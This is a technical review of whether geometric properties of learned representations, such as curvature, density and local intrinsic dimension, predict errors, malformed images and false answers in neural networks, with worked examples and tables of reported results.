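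Ma and colleagues repeated the measurement a third and two thirds of the way through the networks. Curvature predicted accuracy reliably only in the last hidden layer. This fits the argument about linear readouts, since the linear classifier acts on that layer. It would also fit if training produced both the errors and the curvature, because the labels shape that layer most directly. If the shape of the original images were the cause, one might expect some sign of it earlier in the network.

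It is not entirely clear what the curvature score measures. The published procedure multiplies up to 39 principal curvatures together, so shrinking all distances within a class by 5 per cent would multiply the score by more than seven. Yet Ma and colleagues report that average curvature fell by less than 10 per cent over all of training on CIFAR-10, so they probably normalised their values further.

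To test whether curvature matters for accuracy, they added a penalty to the training loss. Apart from a smoothing step, the penalty for each class is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its curvature to that of the flattest class. The penalty is 0 for the flattest class, 0.69 for a class with twice its curvature, and 1.39 for one with four times its curvature. The weight on the penalty grows during training. The table shows what changed.

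| Network and dataset | Variance of class curvature | Correlation of curvature with accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 20.4 → 11.8 | −0.648 → −0.285 | 75.6% → 77.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 23.5 → 13.3 | −0.635 → −0.251 | 71.9% → 73.2% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 25.7 → 14.2 | −0.583 → −0.257 | 70.1% → 71.3% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 27.4 → 13.8 | −0.569 → −0.226 | 71.6% → 72.7% |

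Accuracy rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points in all eight networks tested on these two datasets, and became more even across classes. The effect was much larger on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have over a thousand images and others as few as five. With an ordinary loss, the penalty raised accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 images from 7.7 to 19.5 per cent, while accuracy on classes with more than 100 images fell from 65.9 to 65.1 per cent. The tables don't show the spread across repeated runs, but gains this consistent are unlikely to be chance.

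These results are weaker evidence that curvature causes errors. High-curvature classes are mostly the ones the network gets wrong, so a penalty on curvature directs extra training towards difficult classes, which might reduce errors even if curvature doesn't cause them. One could test this by shuffling the penalties among the classes, or by basing them on each class's error rate instead of its curvature. The weaker correlation after training is also hard to interpret, because correlations tend to shrink when one of the two quantities varies less.

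### Could difficulty cause both?

If a class's images are varied, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, the network will make more errors on it and will probably also scatter its representations more widely. Wider scatter can raise a curvature estimate even if the surface is no more curved, as with the sparse and noisy points on the circle above. *Curvature of high-dimensional data* (2025) found a bias of this kind in an existing estimator of scalar curvature, a related quantity. The bias grew with the noise and with the dimension of the surrounding space.

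Forty neighbours are also 8 per cent of a CIFAR-100 class's training images, so the neighbourhood is not very local. If the class consists of a few separate clumps, such as apples on trees and apples in bowls, a neighbourhood of that size may span more than one and look strongly curved even though each clump is flat.

Ma and colleagues compared curvature with one rival measure, how well each class is separated from the others. During training, the correlation between separation and accuracy weakened, while the correlation between curvature and accuracy grew stronger. Curvature is therefore not just a stand-in for separation. But the comparison doesn't rule out spread, density or label noise as explanations. A stronger test would be to check whether curvature still predicts accuracy among classes that are equal on all three. Even then, the result would apply to classes and not to single images.

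### A closer test on galaxies

Published tests of manifold curvature as a predictor of errors on particular inputs are rare. The closest is by Lutterbach and colleagues, who took representations of 86,471 galaxy images from five pretrained image networks and trained linear readouts to estimate four properties, including brightness and redshift. To avoid fitting curves to sparse neighbours, they trained an autoencoder to describe the representations as a smooth 16-dimensional surface, whose curvature can be computed exactly. This curvature is only as accurate as the fitted surface. On an artificial surface with known curvature, the estimates agreed closely with the true curvature (a median cosine of about 0.96, where 1 is perfect), but moderate noise lowered this to between 0.67 and 0.84.

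They measured the readout's accuracy among the 2,048 nearest neighbours of each of 512 galaxies. Then they removed the part of the readout that came from the surface's bending within the space of representations, left the rest unchanged, and measured again. The full readout was more accurate in 79 to 99 per cent of neighbourhoods, depending on the network and the property. After they tuned the training penalty on large weights, the range was 93 to 100 per cent.

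Here the bending mostly reduced error, and its directions mattered too. A bend taken from a distant part of the surface usually fitted a neighbourhood worse than the neighbourhood's own bend did. A bend of the right size but in the wrong directions helped in only 17 to 34 per cent of neighbourhoods before tuning and 3 to 9 per cent after.

Lutterbach and colleagues stress that, as the formula predicts, the bend can also do harm where it disagrees with the curvature of the property. With the tuned readout, removing the bend helped in 5.8 per cent of the neighbourhoods where the two agreed least and in 2.0 per cent of those where they agreed most. The difference is in the predicted direction, but even where the two agreed least, keeping the bend was better in about 94 per cent of neighbourhoods.

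Several of their other results count against curvature as a warning sign:

- In a test registered in advance, they asked whether the readout's curvature predicts where a linear readout loses most accuracy, once one already knows the spread of the labels and the radius and density of the neighbourhood. It added nothing for brightness, and the result for redshift was inconclusive.
- The average curvature of the surface sometimes went with better readouts and sometimes with worse ones. On the artificial surface the sign depended on how they sampled the points, and on galaxies it depended on the dimension they chose for the surface.
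- For three of the four properties, readouts were least accurate among faint galaxies, but the surface was no more curved there (rank correlation −0.03). The labels themselves were noisier.

A mismatch between the surface's curvature and the property's did appear to go with lower accuracy for brightness and redshift. However, about half of the estimated curvature of the properties was noise. When the team corrected for this, the association disappeared in all five networks for brightness, and with the tuned readout it remained in at most two for redshift. The mismatch can be measured only where the neighbours' true values are available, and the researchers say it is too unreliable to rank individual galaxies.

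For galaxies, letting the readout's bend vary between neighbourhoods increased the share of variation it explained by less than one percentage point. The same correction worked better on 130,744 molecules. It removed 18 to 22 per cent of the local error for three of four chemical properties, although only about half of that gain came from curvature. In all of these problems the readout estimates a number, so the results don't show how often a classifier would choose the wrong label.

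Most other recent attempts to detect false answers from geometry don't measure the curvature of the representations themselves. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) uses Forman–Ricci curvature, which scores the links in a graph and takes less computation than Ollivier–Ricci curvature. Its graph links tokens by attention rather than linking neighbouring representations. In Llama, most parts of the last five layers had lower average curvature when the answer was false, but the values for true and false answers could still overlap a lot.

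*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) detects errors in chains of reasoning from how the hidden states move between steps, and reports that the first wrong step can briefly move away from the region of correct steps. This is closer to measuring distance than curvature. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that the angles between embeddings of questions and answers could not separate correct answers from those that were on the right subject but got a fact wrong. Curvature might separate them, but there is little evidence of that so far, and a study of prompts discussed below found more hallucination in flatter regions.

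### Trajectory curvature and uncertainty

For language models, the more developed line of work concerns the path through successive tokens. If the path is straight, the model could predict where it goes next by simply extending it, and a sharp bend should make the next token harder to predict. King and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this idea on two older open models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. They compared the average of the last three turning angles with the entropy of the model's prediction, which is

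H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th token in its vocabulary. Entropy is 0 bits when the model puts all its probability on one token, and 3 bits when it divides it equally among eight.

More curved paths tended to have higher entropy, but the correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounts for at most roughly 2 per cent of the variation in entropy. If both quantities followed bell curves, the token with the higher curvature would have the higher entropy in about 55 per cent of pairs. The correlation was highest in the middle layers, near where paths are straightest on average, and was similar in both models. Two simpler measures, vector length and step length, predicted entropy less well in those layers.

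The correlation between curvature and entropy develops during training. In the earliest published checkpoints of Pythia, curvature hardly predicts entropy. After about 0.7 per cent of training, the paths in the early and middle layers become much straighter and the correlation rises sharply.

To test whether curvature affects entropy directly, King and colleagues moved a single token's representation in a middle layer by a fifth of the distance to the next token, then let the model continue from there. They did this 300 times per token for each of five sets of directions. Three sets did not depend on the path: any direction, directions in a random plane, and the two directions in which representations vary most across the dataset. In these sets, changes in curvature were not reliably related to changes in entropy. The fourth set used the main directions of the steps in that particular text,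 and the fifth used the plane of the last two steps. In both, changes that increased curvature tended to increase entropy, most strongly in the fifth. The team weighted the results so that changes in curvature were similar in size across all five sets.

This shows that the model's confidence responds to movement along its recent path. It doesn't quite isolate curvature, because those directions probably also carry information about the most recent words, which a nudge changes along with the angle. The effect also reversed in Pythia's late layers, where nudges along the path scrambled the model's ranking of possible next tokens. King and colleagues consider the reversal hard to interpret.

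In a final experiment, they trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 100 million tokens, some with a penalty on curvature in two middle layers and some with that penalty reversed. They compared entropy only on sentences whose path the penalty had straightened and the reversed penalty had bent. Straighter models had slightly lower entropy on all three test datasets, and models with the reversed penalty had higher entropy on two of the three. Validation loss, which depends on the probability a model gives to the actual next token, was about the same for all of them, so straightening made the models more confident but no better at predicting text.

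Entropy measures how uncertain a model is and is calculated without using the correct answer. If a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" at 95 per cent and "Canberra" at 5 per cent, the entropy is 0.29 bits. It would be the same if the two probabilities were swapped and the model were right. After "Her favourite colour is", a model might spread its probability evenly over eight colours, giving an entropy of 3 bits, though none of them would be an error. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) is about confident false answers, which entropy-based detectors miss.

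Bends in the path can also have harmless causes. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) found that words such as "and", "as" and "that" are often easy for a model to predict even though its hidden state departs from the direction of its recent path. These words open a new part of the sentence, so a change of direction is expected.

Uncertain predictions are wrong more often on average, so trajectory curvature may be related to errors. But if it is related to them only through entropy, its correlation with errors can't exceed 0.15, and a user can compute entropy directly from the model's output. King and colleagues did not test whether curvature predicts wrong answers, and they leave open whether straightening improves calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

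### Loss curvature and memorised examples

Loss curvature has produced the highest scores for single examples, but the mistakes it detects are in the training data. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy trained image networks until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. They ranked the training images by loss curvature, averaged over the course of training. Images with high curvature were often rare, ambiguous or mislabelled, while those with low curvature were typical of their class. Of the 60 highest-ranked images in CIFAR-100, 36 belonged to duplicate pairs with different labels, such as a photograph labelled both "girl" and "baby".

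The team changed some labels at random and tested whether loss curvature could identify those images. The table gives the AUROC for loss curvature and two baselines. The first baseline is the network's lack of confidence in the given label. The second, Confident Learning, finds label errors by training on part of the data and checking the predictions on the rest.

| Dataset and share of labels changed | Lack of confidence | Confident Learning | Loss curvature |
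|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.842 | 0.924 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.815 | 0.934 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 0.850 | 0.831 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 0.834 | 0.846 | 0.843 |

Loss curvature worked best when wrong labels were rare, and it had almost no advantage over Confident Learning when they were common.

The three researchers interpret loss curvature as a measure of memorisation. In an earlier study, Feldman and Zhang scored each image by how much a network's prediction for it changed when it was left out of training, which required training thousands of networks. The cosine similarity between those scores and loss curvature was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures are less impressive than they look, because lists of positive numbers tend to have a fairly high cosine similarity even when they are unrelated, about 0.75 if the numbers are drawn uniformly at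 random between 0 and 1.

*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* later reported a strong linear trend between input curvature and memorisation. It grouped images with similar memorisation scores and plotted the highest curvature in each group, which is appropriate for a theorem about an upper limit. A linear trend in these maxima does not show that an individual image's curvature closely follows its memorisation score.

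When a network memorises an image with a wrong label, it gives the label it was taught, so its output isn't an error in the usual sense. During training, the network's loss curvature rose and then fell on the training images but kept rising on new images. Loss curvature can therefore help reveal whether an image was in the training set, which is different from whether the network classifies it correctly.

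The experiment with changed labels also distinguishes loss curvature from the curvature of the data manifold in pixel space. Changing an image's label does not alter its pixels, its neighbours or any surface through them, yet it moved the relabelled images towards the top of the ranking. These images all had labels that conflicted with those of similar images, which can happen even on a flat surface.

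## Local dimension as a predictor of malformed or false output

Estimating density or curvature requires knowing the dimension of the surface, which may differ from place to place. Local intrinsic dimension (LID), the number of independent directions in which nearby data vary, is 1 on a thread and 2 on a sheet. Several research groups have proposed LID as a warning sign, on the theory that a malformed image or a false answer has a higher LID than a good one. Unlike the class averages of Brown and colleagues, their scores can rank individual outputs.

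### Estimating dimension from distances

The standard estimators infer local dimension from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points cover an m-dimensional surface evenly, halving the search radius leaves 1/2ᵐ of the neighbours, which is a quarter of them in two dimensions and about one in a thousand in ten. In high dimensions, most of a point's neighbours are therefore almost as far away as the furthest one.

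The maximum-likelihood estimator, which Levina and Bickel introduced in 2004, uses the distances Q₁ to Q_T from a point to its T nearest neighbours:

m = 1 / [average of ln(Q_T / Q_j) over j = 1, …, T − 1].

Suppose a point's five nearest neighbours are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 centimetres away. Dividing the largest distance by each of the other four and taking natural logarithms gives 0.69, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.11. Their average is 0.345, and the estimated dimension is the reciprocal, 2.9. If the distances are instead 0.80, 0.90, 0.94, 0.97 and 1.00 centimetres, the average falls to 0.105 and the estimate rises to 9.5.

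An estimate from five neighbours has a typical error of about half its value. Using 500 neighbours reduces the typical error to below 5 per cent but makes the neighbourhood less local. The formula also assumes that density is constant across the neighbourhood, so uneven density can produce a high LID estimate even on a flat sheet. For example, a point in a sparse gap beside a dense cluster has many neighbours at nearly the same distance, which raises the estimate.

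Another estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds some value μ is μ^(−d). The ratio exceeds 1.1 for 83 per cent of points on a two-dimensional sheet, but for only 39 per cent in ten dimensions. TwoNN finds the d that best fits the ratios of all the points, so it gives one dimension for the whole dataset and cannot rank single inputs.

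Both estimators use only ratios of distances, so multiplying every representation by 10 doesn't change their results, although it would change density or curvature. A smooth, reversible change of coordinates also leaves the true LID unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density scores therefore doesn't apply to the true LID, but such a change can still alter an estimate from a finite sample.

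### How a generator could have too many directions

In photographs of hands, the pose and lighting vary gradually, but the number of fingers does not. An image generator that has learned the data imperfectly might produce images partway between a five-fingered hand and a six-fingered one. Such an image can vary in an extra direction, along which the sixth finger grows or shrinks. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) argues that these spurious directions explain many malformed images. Its theory concerns the surface formed by everything the generator can produce, not the surface of the training images.

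One can estimate the dimension of that surface from a diffusion model without finding any neighbours. Suppose the data lie on a flat sheet in a room, and someone moves a point by a small random amount in all three directions. The model has to work out the movement from the point's new position. The point's height above the sheet reveals the perpendicular part. The two parts along the sheet cannot be recovered, because the point could have started somewhere else on the sheet. If each part has a variance of 1, the smallest possible average squared error is 2, which is the dimension of the sheet.

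Sobieski and colleagues prove, under idealised conditions, that a model's squared error when removing a little noise from an image estimates the local intrinsic dimension of the model's learned manifold at that image. A real network also makes avoidable mistakes that add to this error. A high error can therefore mean either that the local dimension is high or that the network handles the image badly for some other reason.

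### Three ways to flag a malformed hand

The team generated 128 images with a diffusion model trained on photographs of hands, and one person labelled each image as correct or malformed. In a later test, people judged about 29 per cent of this model's images to be malformed. At that rate, fewer than 40 of the 128 images would be malformed.

The first score they tested measures instability. They added a small amount of noise, with standard deviation β, to the random input from which the model generates an image, and repeated this 32 times. The instability score is the total variance of the resulting images. For small β, it is approximately

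β²(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_m²),

where m is the LID and σᵢ is how much the generator stretches the i-th direction. Suppose β is 0.1 and an image has three directions with stretches of 2, 1 and 1. The score is 0.01 × (4 + 1 + 1) = 0.06. A fourth direction with a stretch of 1 raises it to 0.07. Increasing the first stretch from 2 to 2.24 has the same effect, although it only makes an existing variation larger. LID rises only in the first case, so it should be the better indicator if spurious directions are the cause.

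The third score, from earlier work by Aithal and colleagues, is the variance of the model's guesses at the final image during part of the generation process. On the hands, LID separated malformed images from correct ones best, and instability did slightly better than the variance. But the team chose the noise level for LID and the time window for the variance by how well they worked on the same labelled images, so both scores would probably do worse on new images.

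Results on other datasets were weaker. The table gives the AUROC for detecting malformed images.

| Generated images | Variance of guesses | Instability | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Human faces | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Simple shapes | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

LID performed clearly worse than instability on animal faces and about as well elsewhere. By another measure, which depends more on the highest-scoring images, LID ranked first or tied for first on all four datasets. Even so, an AUROC of about 0.6 is only slightly better than guessing.

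### Lowering the dimension during generation

Sobieski and colleagues also tested whether reducing LID prevents malformed images. Their correction, called Intrinsic Quenching, is applied during a limited range of denoising steps. At each of these steps, it shifts the image in the direction that lowers the LID score fastest. For hands, this shift was 8 per cent of the size of the model's own adjustment at that step. The correction skipped images whose score was already in the lowest 40 per cent.

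Two people then judged images that different methods had made from the same starting noise. The table gives the share they considered malformed, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Generated images | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 29.3% (24.1–35.1) | 9.0% (6.1–13.1) |
| Human faces | 8.2% (7.0–9.4) | 4.2% (3.4–5.1) |
| Animal faces | 6.9% (5.9–8.1) | 5.9% (4.9–7.0) |
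| Handwritten digits | 37.3% (33.2–41.6) | 10.2% (7.8–13.1) |
| Simple shapes | 25.8% (19.0–34.0) | 9.4% (5.4–15.7) |

The correction greatly reduced the rate of malformed hands, while the best rival method only lowered it to 25.8 per cent. The correction also reduced the rate on a related type of generator, from 43.8 to 7.8 per cent. Diversity among the correct images was about the same with and without the correction, so the improvement didn't come from producing less varied hands.

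The human judgements are less reliable than the intervals imply, because the intervals don't account for bias or differences between judges. The two judges didn't know which method had made each image, but each method's images appeared in the same position in every grid, so the judges could have learned which position usually had the best hands. Standards also differ between people. Other people labelled the images in separate tests of the correction's settings, and the malformed rate levelled off at about 30 per cent even over the best range of correction strengths.

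On Stable Diffusion XL, a large general-purpose image generator, the correction reduced malformed hands from 77.1 to 53.1 per cent of 64 images. The team found no single setting that worked for every kind of error. They suggest that in a model with such varied output, a correct hand in front of a patterned background may have the same LID as a six-fingered hand in front of a plain one. If so, LID is useful mainly for comparing images with similar content.

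### What the intervention leaves open

LID and malformed hands could be correlated without a causal link. Unusual poses, for example, might have more local directions and also be harder to draw correctly. The correction is stronger evidence because the corrected and uncorrected images start from the same noise, so different starting points can't explain the result.

However, the intervention doesn't isolate dimension. Sobieski and colleagues show that lowering their score also pushes an image towards a nearby peak in the model's probability distribution, so higher density might be what prevents the errors. Their simplest test supports this possibility. The data were points in 25 clusters on a plane, and a generated point was an error if it was more than three standard deviations from the nearest cluster centre. The data vary in both of the plane's dimensions everywhere, so there were no spurious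 directions to remove, but the correction still reduced errors from 20.2 to 8.9 per cent.

The theory also requires the added noise to be small. The correction for hands used noise with a standard deviation of 2 to 5, while pixel values in this type of model usually range from −1 to 1. At these levels, the score probably reflects broad features such as the arrangement of the fingers. The score may therefore be useful for finding malformed hands, but it is not strictly a local dimension. An experiment that raised density by the same amount without lowering the score would help to show whether density or the score matters.

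### Stretching, rank and creases

Humayun, Amara and colleagues (2025), in *What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?*, measured density, dimension and something close to curvature in the same image generators. They treat a generator as a function made of many flat pieces. Within each piece, the generator multiplies its input by a matrix, which stretches or shrinks each of a set of perpendicular directions by a fixed factor. (Many modern generators are smooth, so for them this is an approximation.)

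| Measure | Calculation | Stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Local scaling | Sum of the logarithms of the factors | Density; high scaling means low density |
| Local rank | Effective number of directions with large factors | Local dimension |
| Local complexity | Number of flat pieces near the input | Curvature, loosely |

If a piece has two directions and stretches both by a factor of 2, areas become four times as large, so the density falls to a quarter. The local scaling is ln 4, or 1.39. The local rank is exp(−Σ α ln α), where each share α is a stretch factor divided by the total of the factors. Two equal shares give a rank of 2. If the factors are instead 3.96 and 0.04, the total is the same but the rank is only 1.06. Areas then shrink to 0.16 of their original size, so the density rises about sixfold. Squashing one direction therefore both lowers the dimension and raises the density.

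Local complexity is a weak substitute for curvature because it counts the creases where flat pieces meet but does not measure how sharply the surface folds at each one. A crease may not bend the surface at all if the generator only stretches it more on one side than on the other.

Most of the results concern the decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns the model's internal code into pixels. Humayun and colleagues encoded photographs from ImageNet and found that visually busy images had higher local scaling, and therefore lower density. Adding noise to a photograph usually raised its scaling, and blurring lowered it. A blurred photograph therefore appears to be in a denser region than the sharp original, although most people would consider the blurred version worse.

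They also grouped 50,000 images by local scaling. Variety within each group rose towards the middle of the range and then fell. For generated images, predicted human preference rose slightly and then dropped at the highest scaling, especially when the generator followed its prompt less strictly. Steering the generator towards higher scaling added texture and variety to the images and raised predicted preference in most groups. Moderately low density therefore accompanied better images, and predicted preference dropped only in the sparsest regions. These preferences came from a model trained to imitate human ratings, and the study did not test how well any of the measures detects malformed images.

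One of their observations is closer to a test of failure. They examined a flat slice through the codes for images of a fox, a cat and a dog. The decoder produced recognisable images between the three codes and broken images further out, where local scaling and complexity were lower and local rank was higher. Only rank changed in the direction that its theory of failure predicts. This was a single slice through one model, but it shows that a generator can assign high density to places where its images are broken.

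### The likelihood paradox

Some generators can compute a likelihood, the probability density the model assigns to an image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that three types of generator can unexpectedly assign higher likelihoods to images unlike their training data than to images like it. Models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training data.

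These models don't generate house numbers, which is puzzling. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain this by distinguishing density from total probability, which is density multiplied by volume. Their example has two Gaussian clouds in three dimensions, one shaped like a sheet and the other like a thread.

Suppose the sheet is 1 centimetre long, 1 centimetre wide and 0.0001 centimetres thick, and contains 99.9 per cent of the probability. The thread is also 1 centimetre long but only 0.0001 centimetres across in both other directions, and contains the remaining 0.1 per cent. The sheet has 10,000 times the thread's volume but only 999 times its probability, so the thread is about ten times as dense, even though only one sample in a thousand falls on it. A thinner thread could be just as dense with a far smaller share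 of the probability.

In this account, images of house numbers lie in a region of low local dimension, because simple images have fewer local directions of variation than photographs of animals. This also explains why the paradox arises when the foreign images are simpler than the training data, but not the reverse. If the foreign images had more local directions than the training data, they would occupy more volume, so high density there would give them substantial probability and the model would generate them.

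The explanation shows how a model can give images high density yet rarely generate them, but not why it assigns density to house numbers. For that, Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier studies, which found that one type of generator responds strongly to correlations between nearby pixels. Simple foreign images can have these correlations too. Their own detector accepts an image as familiar only if both its likelihood and its LID under the model are high. They report that it matches or beats the best previous methods that use the same generators.

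*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gave an explanation that doesn't involve local dimension. In a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample is about 55 units away from it. Typical samples therefore have a moderate density, and a very high density can be as suspicious as a very low one. The paper's test checks whether an image's likelihood is typical of the training data, and it worked on several of the difficult pairs of datasets. The two explanations are compatible, but a likelihood test alone would miss an out-of-distribution image whose likelihood happened to be typical.

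Kamkari and colleagues treat low LID as a warning sign, whereas Sobieski and colleagues treat high LID as one. Low LID can also indicate copying. Sobieski and colleagues cite work by Ross and others in which memorised images had unusually low LID. A general failure detector would therefore have to flag both extremes, with thresholds that depend on the model and the subject. Detecting a foreign image is also a different task from predicting a wrong label, as Jaeger and colleagues found for density.

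*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) had earlier proposed detecting adversarial examples with LID estimates from a classifier's hidden layers. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* that this method was ineffective when the attacker had made the examples with a different network.

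### False answers in language models

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proposed that true answers have lower LID than false ones. They reasoned that true answers should resemble ordinary human text, which they expected to be more structured. A false answer mixes a human prompt with a continuation the model made up, and they expected this mixture to occupy a more complicated region.

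They tested the idea on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. They estimated local intrinsic dimension (LID) by applying the maximum-likelihood formula to the 500 nearest neighbours of each answer's last-token vector at a middle layer. Without example questions in the prompt, LID's average AUROC for the smaller model was 0.737, or 0.746 with a correction for uneven density. The best competing method, semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they disagree in meaning, scored 0.694. For the larger model, corrected LID scored 0.764 and semantic entropy 0.736. With five example questions in the prompt, LID's advantage was 0.01 or less, and for the larger model LID did worse on one dataset.

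The neighbourhoods in this test weren't very local. If all the neighbours came from the same 2,000 answers, each neighbourhood contained a quarter of the dataset. A score computed over so many points may depend as much on an answer's distance from the typical answer as on the local dimension around it.

In a later study, *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the LID method on two newer models trained to follow instructions and could not reproduce the effect. The table compares AUROCs on the three datasets that both studies used. The first study's results are from prompts without example questions.

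| Dataset | Yin and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Wang and colleagues, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.767 | 0.506 | 0.527 |
| TriviaQA | 0.771 | 0.499 | 0.497 |
| HotpotQA | 0.708 | 0.517 | 0.552 |

LID averaged 0.530 and 0.558 across all five datasets in the later study, close to chance. Semantic entropy also did badly on Llama (0.531) but reached 0.656 on Mistral, so a harder test does not fully explain LID's drop.

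One possible cause is where the answers end. Yin and colleagues observed that LID falls sharply towards the end of an answer. In the later study, Llama often kept writing after it had answered, until it reached the 30-token limit. Its last token could therefore have a high LID because the text stopped mid-sentence, whether or not the answer was right. Cutting every answer after its first sentence improved the LID method. But Mistral usually stopped after one sentence without being cut, and the LID method hardly worked for it either.

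The two studies also defined a correct answer differently. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. Wang and colleagues accepted exact matches and asked a language model to judge the rest. A long but correct answer can fail the overlap test, so the first study's LID scores may partly have detected long answers, though neither study settles whether they did.

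Wang and colleagues had more success using dimension to choose a layer. They used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of the full set of answer vectors at each layer, and selected the first layer where it peaked, ignoring small early peaks. They then trained a small network on that layer's vectors to recognise false answers. Its average AUROC was 0.725 for Llama and 0.853 for Mistral, compared with 0.684 and 0.807 when trained on the layer with the highest dimension overall.

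Most of this performance comes from the trained network, which learns from labelled answers. Picking the layer by the network's loss on held-out answers worked almost as well, with 0.725 and 0.846. The dimension rule had a clearer advantage on summaries, and it took about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues treat high dimension as a good sign because they take it to mean that a layer contains more information. That doesn't contradict the theory of Yin and colleagues, which compares answers within one layer. Yin and colleagues also found that average dimension tended to rise as a model learned to follow instructions, and that it was correlated with how well the model generalised. Models with higher average dimension could therefore make fewer errors, even if false answers had higher dimension than true ones within each model.

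### Counting directions within one text

Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) counted directions differently in *D-Score*. They put the vectors of all the tokens in a text into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the vectors extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The D-Score is the number of singular values that are at least 1/τ of the largest. If the values are 100, 40, 12 and 3 and τ is 10, the score is 3.

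The researchers expect false text to have a higher D-Score because, when a text contradicts what the model has learned, its vectors may carry traces of the contradiction in additional directions. They point out that the D-Score differs from the usual intrinsic dimension. A thread that winds through a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but the points along it spread in three directions, so its D-Score could be 3.

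One team tested three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on texts that people had checked for false or unsupported statements. The AUROC was between 0.629 and 0.670 on a set of factual errors, and between 0.573 and 0.615 on summaries that had to agree with a source. An earlier score based on the same hidden states reached at most 0.584 on the factual errors and 0.550 on the summaries. The effect is in the same direction as in Yin and colleagues' original results, but smaller. These figures come from the best layer for each model, which the team chose after seeing the results.

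For Llama 3 8B, the AUROC on factual errors rose from 0.670 to 0.725 when the team kept only the false texts that the model labeled false when prompted. This fits their explanation, since a model can't detect a contradiction of a fact it hasn't learned. But a user could find these errors by prompting the model directly. The result is also based on only the 118 texts that remained.

Length could explain some of the D-Score's success. The score can't exceed the number of tokens, so longer texts can score higher. The researchers also counted a text as false if it contained a single false or unsupported passage, which is more likely in a longer text. A detector that only counted words might therefore do better than chance. The researchers recommend calibrating the score separately for texts of different lengths, but they haven't yet reported how well it works among texts of the same length.

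## Points where no smooth manifold fits

Density, curvature and local dimension describe the surface around a data point, so using them assumes that such a surface exists. No smooth surface fits at a singularity, such as a cusp, a pinch point or a place where the dimension changes. Robinson and colleagues predict that a language model will give less stable answers when a prompt contains a token at or near a singularity.

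### What a singularity does to a count of neighbours

When points evenly cover a d-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a small distance r of a point grows as r^d, so plotting the log of this count against log r gives a straight line with slope d.

Suppose instead that a thread meets a sheet, and that within r centimetres of the join there are 100r points on the thread and 100r² on the sheet. The total is 11 at 0.1 centimetres, 200 at 1 centimetre and 11,000 at 10 centimetres. The count grows 18-fold over the first tenfold increase in radius and 55-fold over the second, so the slope rises from about 1.3 to 1.7. It rises because most neighbours are on the thread close to the join and on the sheet further out.

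A cusp also changes the slope. On a horn whose radius is the square of the distance from its tip, the surface area within a small distance r of the tip grows as r³, so the slope there is 3 even though the surface is two-dimensional.

Pinch points are harder to detect this way. Where two sheets touch at a single point, the count around that point is twice the count for one sheet at every small radius, which shifts the line upwards without changing its slope. Around a point slightly to one side, however, the count begins to include points from the second sheet at some radius, and the line gets steeper for a while.

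### Words with several meanings

A word with two senses could produce a pinch point. The vector for "mole" should be close to those for "birthmark" and "counterspy", but those two vectors should be far from each other. Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, imagine a smooth space of meanings in which the two senses of "mole" are separate points. Because both senses share one word, and so one vector, the two points become a single point where their neighbourhoods meet.

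Deleting a single point from a smooth surface of two or more dimensions leaves the point's neighbourhood in one piece, but deleting a pinch point splits the neighbourhood into one piece for each sense of the word. To detect words at pinch points, Jakubowski and colleagues took the 50 nearest neighbours of each word, kept only the direction from the word to each neighbour, and measured how far apart the resulting clusters were.

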